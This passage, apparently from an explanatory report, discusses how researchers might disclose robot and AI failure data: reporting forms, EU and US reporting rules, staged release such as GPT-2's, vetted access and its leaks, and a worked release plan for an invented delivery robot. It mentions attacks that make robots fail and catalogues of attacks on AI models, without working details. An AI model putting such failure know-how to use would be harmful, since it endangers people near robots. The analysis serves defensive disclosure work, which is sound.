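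Longpre and colleagues examine whom to tell about a flaw. In their survey, people reporting flaws often had to fill in several forms requiring much the same information. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, the researchers built an online form that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. Its broad definition of a flaw, which includes hazards that have not yet harmed anyone, comes partly from a 2025 paper on flaw disclosure by Longpre and others. One of the form's first questions is whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, which for a robot failure is close to asking whether it is dual-use.

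The form accepts reports about any AI system, so the shiny-lid failure would qualify, but it doesn't seem to have been designed with robots in mind. None of the 32 organisations is mainly a robot manufacturer, although Hugging Face and NVIDIA both publish robot software. AI developers said they needed to know the model, its version and how the user had accessed it. A robot manufacturer would also need to know the gripper, the camera and the lighting.

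Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem the six manufacturers face, which is flaws that spread through retrained models. They also postpone testing whether the form leads to more reports or faster handling. They acknowledge that collecting reports on unrepaired flaws in one place could attract attackers, and their system doesn't store the reports centrally. This reduces the risk, but each recipient still has a copy.

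*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that would send each report to everyone subscribed to a tag, such as the name of a model. Manufacturers that built arms on a VLA could subscribe to its tag and learn of the shiny-lid failure at the same time, without telling the university or one another which model they used. A centre would have to check its subscribers, because an attacker could also sign up. The proposal is probably the most useful one for shared robot models, but it covers only reporting, and retraining the arms would take just as long.

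### What the law requires in December 2026

Disclosure policies are mostly voluntary, but some companies have a legal duty to report under two sets of rules that already cover some robots and automated vehicles.

| Rule and event | Who reports, and to whom | How fast | Whether the public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: a malicious person has exploited a vulnerability | The manufacturer, to a national security response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy | Not as a rule, but the manufacturer must tell affected users |
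| EU Cyber Resilience Act: a severe security incident | The same | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report a month after that | The same |
| US crash order: a death, a hospital visit, an airbag release, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Listed companies, to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator | Within five days | Yes, except for up to three items that companies may claim as confidential |
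| US crash order: lesser damage involving an automated driving system | The same | By the 15th of the following month | The same |

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including most modern robot arms and robot vacuums. It excludes products under the EU's separate rules for motor vehicles and medical devices, so it would not normally cover a robotaxi or a surgical robot. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other requirements will apply from 11 December 2027. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the reporting duties also cover products already on the market, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them.

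The first duty in the table applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious person exploited the flaw without the owner's permission. A laboratory's demonstration on its own robot doesn't count. The shiny-lid failure would count only if somebody had used it for sabotage, and even then lawyers could dispute whether a shiny box is a cyber threat. Severe incidents include those that affect a product's ability to protect its important functions, which might cover a saboteur disabling a robot's arm. The Act was plainly written with digital attacks in mind, so it is unclear how far it covers physical ones.

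From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact point for reports. They must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which will usually last at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has developed. This duty could help with shared models if a VLA counts as a component. If one of the six manufacturers found a vulnerability in the VLA, it would then have to tell the model's developers, but not the other five manufacturers.

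The EU's Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, is a product-safety law, so it is more relevant to a robot that drops things on people. A manufacturer with reason to believe that its machine breaks the regulation and endangers people will have to inform national authorities immediately. This duty will apply even when there is no attacker, but it does not extend to informing the public.

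In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) binds only the manufacturers and operators named on an attached list. They must report crashes on public roads if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash. Reports due within five days also cover driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. A company that fails to report can be penalized up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The order runs for three years from April 2025. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA has applied to extend its approval to collect the data. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reports essential to the agency's work.

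Much of what interests an attacker would never appear in these reports. If a traffic cone makes a robotaxi stop without hitting anything, its operator has no crash to report. Collisions in a simulator don't have to be reported either, because they don't happen on a public road. The order also applies only to road vehicles, so it doesn't require factories to report robot arm accidents to NHTSA.

None of the three rules governs a researcher who releases a failure dataset. The US order binds the listed companies, and the Machinery Regulation applies to people who make and sell machines. The Cyber Resilience Act requires reports from manufacturers of digital products supplied commercially. It defines software as computer code, so a collection of videos and labels does not qualify. A failure simulator is code, and a company that sold one could count as a manufacturer. Its duties would cover flaws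 in the simulator, not the failures that the simulator finds in other companies' robots.

The Act does let anyone report a vulnerability to a national response team or ENISA. The recipient must keep the information confidential, and the report creates no new obligations for the sender. If a malicious person has already exploited the flaw, the team must tell the manufacturer without delay. The university group could use this route if the manufacturers didn't answer, provided the team accepted a dropped box as a vulnerability. None of these rules would prevent the group from uploading all 300 failures without telling anyone.

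## Partial release, and how to choose a form of it

A research group that may lawfully release all its records of robot failures can also release only some of them. Righetti and Boulanin treat openness as a continuum and list eight ways to limit the risk of sharing work. A few, such as building anti-tamper devices into a product or lobbying for regulation, have little bearing on failure material. The relevant ones are removing details, releasing in stages, admitting only vetted users, reducing what the release can do, and attaching a licence that forbids certain uses. Attackers can get around all of these, and each makes the material less useful to honest readers.

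### Removing details

The simplest approach is to publish a finding without the details needed to repeat it. A paper could report that some robot arms drop boxes with shiny lids but leave out which arms, which lids and how often. Righetti and Boulanin point to researchers in AI drug discovery who left out problematic details when they wrote about the field's dual-use risks.

This keeps the details from everyone, including people who would use them well. Another laboratory can't check the claim, and the maker of a different arm can't tell whether its own product has the problem. An attacker may still be able to work out what is missing. Somebody who reads that shiny lids matter no longer has to test shapes, weights and colours, and may need only a few attempts to find the right lid.

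### GPT-2 and how long a delay lasts

A staged release withholds part of the work from everyone for a limited time. The best-known example is the release of GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that the company feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released the smallest of four versions immediately, two larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, it monitored online forums for signs of misuse.

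In August, without waiting for OpenAI to release its largest model, two master's students at Brown University published their own version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and two colleagues, describes how they made it. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the public code of Grover, the fake-news model, and collected web pages to stand in for OpenAI's unpublished training data. They estimated that the computing was worth about $50,000. They didn't know exactly how OpenAI had cleaned its data, but their model performed similarly to OpenAI's on most of the text collections they tried.

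The delay therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months rather than nine. It might have ended sooner, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One of these was a student at the Technical University of Munich, who announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. Other researchers talked him out of it. A delay lasts only as long as everyone who can replicate the work chooses not to publish.

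The Brown students thought that withholding the model was pointless if they could rebuild it so easily, and that such models were the best tools for detecting fake text. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan also contrasted OpenAI's delay with the month or so that is common before software flaws are disclosed. The comparison only partly works, because a software delay usually ends with a patch, and OpenAI had no equivalent fix to wait for.

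It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found minimal evidence of planned misuse, which could mean that its caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The company was judging its own decision, and it admitted that it could not easily observe skilled groups such as state agencies. By the end of the delay, other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was keeping to its plan in order to give the field a test case.

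Honest researchers had to wait too. OpenAI made the wait less of a problem in May by publishing sample text from all four versions, which people could use to build detectors before they had the models. Similarly, a robotics group could publish some of its simulator's recordings before releasing the simulator, so that others could use them to train failure checkers.

Replication has become far cheaper since then. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 and that he can now train a slightly better model for about $73. The students' substitute for the training data also stayed in use after the dispute, and people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

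A competent outsider could rebuild a general program for finding robot failures, as they could GPT-2, but a product's real control software is much harder to get. A delay should therefore last much longer for a simulator that contains this software than for the general program. A delay is also easier to justify when something useful, such as an update to the robots, will happen before it ends.

### Access for vetted users

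Under controlled access, only people the owner has approved can get the material. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that online repositories could ask people to prove their identity and state their intended use, as companies that make synthetic genes already do.

OpenAI set stricter terms for GPT-2 when it gave early access to research teams at four institutions, including Cornell University and a centre that studies terrorism. Under its standard agreement, a partner could not pass the model on, had to report on its research every four weeks and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. The partner could publish only with OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Solaiman and colleagues say these agreements took extensive negotiation.

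They also warn that having more partners makes a leak more likely. Suppose each partner has a 2% chance of leaking the material in a year, independently of the others. With four partners, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 8%, and with 40 it is about 55%.

Access restrictions have failed quickly in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws, to selected companies. A few members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an outside contractor and that the group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report, describes an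 earlier case in which Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on a server, and the model itself leaked 12 days later.

These leaks differ in how far the owner can repair them. Anthropic could in principle shut out the intruders, because the model was still on computers it controlled. Stability AI could not retrieve copies of a file that people had already downloaded. Giving vetted users remote access to a failure simulator is therefore safer than sending them copies.

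The main objection to vetting is that it favours large companies and weakens independent checks. Anthropic's list included more than 40 technology companies, among them Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026). If a robot manufacturer drew up a similar list for its failure data, a workshop with three robot arms would probably not be on it. A researcher who needs the manufacturer's permission to publish might also be less critical of its product.

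Somebody other than the owner can choose who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to do this, so that testers wouldn't fear losing access after an unflattering result. Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting people once for several models, as some genetics databases do, which would save small laboratories from repeated negotiations. These measures would reduce the owner's bias fairly well, but somebody would have to pay for the board, and small groups would still spend time applying. Public release remains the better check on a manufacturer, so it makes sense to restrict only the parts of a release that need it.

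### A simulator behind an interface

An owner can also limit what a release lets people do, for example by letting them submit tests to a simulator and see the results without getting the program. VicOne says it did this at its robot security contest at DEF CON in August 2026, where each team got an isolated simulation of two small robots and could reach it only through the contest's interface. The company's stated aim was to let people try attacks without endangering anyone near a live robot, so it may not have intended to keep the simulator secret.

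The interface still let the teams find weaknesses, which was the purpose of the contest. VicOne (2026) reports that the teams solved nearly every core challenge at least once and all but one advanced challenge. VicOne released its free add-on for NVIDIA's simulator on the last day. These details all come from VicOne, which sells a fuller version of the add-on.

With a failure simulator, this arrangement would let outsiders learn how the robot behaves in scenes they choose without giving them its software. The owner could count the tests and close a suspicious account. An attacker could still learn a lot by running enough tests, and could use the results to train a failure predictor like the one in Kanwal and colleagues' search tool.

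A limit on the number of tests would help. If one scene in 50 makes the robot fail, someone who tests ten random scenes has an 18% chance of finding a failure, compared with 64% for someone who tests 50. But the limit hinders honest testers just as much. They also have to show the owner every scene they try, and they can't repeat their work if the owner changes the software or switches off the server.

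### Licences that forbid misuse

A licence sets conditions on people who already have the material, so it works only on those who obey it or whom the owner can find and sue. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) examined 77 clauses in seven AI licences, including one for the robotics platform GRID, and found that nearly all the restrictions simply prohibit a use.

Licence conditions often disappear as people build on one another's work. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models from Hugging Face into software projects. In 35.5% of these transitions, the project dropped the model's restrictive clauses and adopted a more permissive licence. Many of these developers were probably careless rather than malicious, but anyone who got the model from their projects might never see the restrictions.

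Righetti and Boulanin still see some use for such licence terms, because an owner can cite them when revoking access or refusing updates. The terms are harder to write for failure material. A clause against "causing a robot to fail" would forbid the tests the material is for, and a clause that mentions intent would leave honest companies needing legal advice on what it covers. A licence may be worth adding to another restriction, but it gives little protection alone.

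### A risk matrix and its disputed scores

Righetti and Boulanin offer an example of a risk matrix for deciding how much to restrict a piece of work. Users score likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 each and multiply the two scores.

| | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium |
| Medium likelihood (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, high |
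| High likelihood (3) | 3, medium | 6, high | 9, high |

The key beneath the matrix rates scores of 1 to 3 as low risk, 4 to 6 as medium and 6 to 9 as high, so a score of 6 is both medium and high. A medium risk calls for measures to reduce it, while a high one calls for drastic action or avoiding the risk altogether. For a dataset that scores 6, this could mean either removing a few recordings or publishing nothing.

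A score of 3 has a similar problem: the matrix labels it medium, but the key labels it low. Together the two scores fill four of the nine cells. The obvious fix is to use the labels in the cells, which are stricter in both cases. The matrix would still not account for the benefits of a release, which Righetti and Boulanin want people to weigh separately, or for whether anyone can fix the failure.

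### The Failure-First project's four factors

Failure-First, a research project that catalogues attacks on AI models and robots, proposes judging each finding by four factors:

- Severity is the worst physical harm the attack could cause, in the most dangerous setting where someone might plausibly use the robot.
- Reproducibility is how easily someone else could repeat the attack, given the skill, equipment and access it takes.
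- Defensibility is whether a defence is known, even if nobody has deployed it yet.
- Asymmetry is whether disclosure would help attackers or defenders more.

The project would use the factors to sort each finding into one of three tiers. For the most worrying tier, it would publish only the general pattern, not the working details. It would publish the middle tier with advice on defence, and the lowest tier like any other research.

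This proposal comes from one project, Failure-First, which published it on its own website without outside validation. The project rated 13 kinds of attack by its own judgement and accepts that other analysts could reach different conclusions. It has also used its labels inconsistently. In the original proposal, "Tier 1" means the most dangerous findings, but in a later report it means findings that are safe to publish in full.

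The later report has a useful test for datasets. It counts a collection of attacks as a playbook when the examples are specific enough to repeat, work on other systems and are more immediately useful for attack than for defence. Failure-First says its own collection partly meets all three conditions, and it keeps the collection private.

The project also acknowledges that some findings can't be stated without giving the method away. Its example is an ordinary-sounding instruction that causes harm because of the robot's surroundings. The case of the traffic cones in San Francisco was similar, since explaining the problem also explained how to stop a car. With such findings, researchers can't leave out the method, so they can only choose whom to tell and when.

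### One release, component by component

Suppose a university group has built a failure simulator for the Tern 2, an invented delivery robot that travels on pavements in several cities. The manufacturer lent the group the robot's control software. The group also has 1,000 labelled recordings of failures and a search policy trained to find the robot's weak points. In 900 recordings, the fault begins in the robot's sensors or motors. The other 100 involve an object that a passer-by could put near the robot. In 80 of these the robot stops and waits, and in 20 it drives into the road. The manufacturer expects to retrain the robot's model within six months.

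The 100 failures with objects seem to meet the five conditions for an attack, so the group tries the matrix. It gives the stops a 3 because they are very likely to attract pranksters but not severe, and the road failures a 6 because they are moderately likely and very severe. Both scores are disputed.

The four factors are more helpful here. A collision in the road could kill someone, anyone can place an object, and a repair is months away, so publishing now would mostly help attackers. The stops do little harm, and people in the street can already see them. The group could decide as follows.

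| Component | Decision | Reason | New fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search code | Publish now | Similar programs are already public, and it reveals nothing about the Tern 2 without the robot's software | The control software is already circulating, so anyone could run the search on it |
| Simulator | Restrict the full version to vetted testers, through an interface, and publish a version with a generic robot | A copy with the real software would allow unlimited private tests | The manufacturer publishes the software itself, so the restriction no longer protects anything |
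| Learned search policy | Delay until the robots have the retrained model | It is a compact guide to the current model's weak points | The policy still finds failures in the retrained model, so the group should keep it back |
| 900 recordings of internal faults | Publish now | An outsider can't cause them | A test shows that something outside the robot can trigger one of the faults |
| 80 recordings of stops | Publish after telling the manufacturer | The harm is small, and passers-by can see the behaviour for themselves | Robots turn out to stop where they block ambulances or wheelchair users |
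| 20 recordings of road failures | Restrict to the manufacturer and the safety authorities until the repair | The harm could be fatal, and the recordings show how to cause it | Somebody causes one in the street, so the public needs a warning at once |
| Labels | Generalise into totals for each type of failure | A full list would describe the recordings that the group is withholding | The group has released all the recordings, so it can release the list too |

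The group has to consider the components together. If it published all 1,000 labels but only 980 recordings, a reader could look up the labels of the 20 missing recordings and learn which objects send the robot into the road. The published recordings could also help someone adjust the generic simulator until it behaved like a Tern 2.

The group could check for this by giving everything it plans to publish to a colleague who hasn't seen the withheld material, and asking the colleague to rebuild the road failures. If the colleague managed it in a week, the group would need to hold back more. If the colleague needed several months and a borrowed robot, the plan would probably keep others from rebuilding the failures until the retrained model was ready.

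The six-month estimate is the weakest part of the plan because the manufacturer might miss it. The group should agree on a date with the manufacturer beforehand, as in coordinated disclosure. If the date passes without a repair, the group could still withhold the 20 recordings but warn the cities that objects near a Tern 2 can send it into the road. An attacker who saw the warning would know roughly what to try, but the cities could keep the robots off busy streets.
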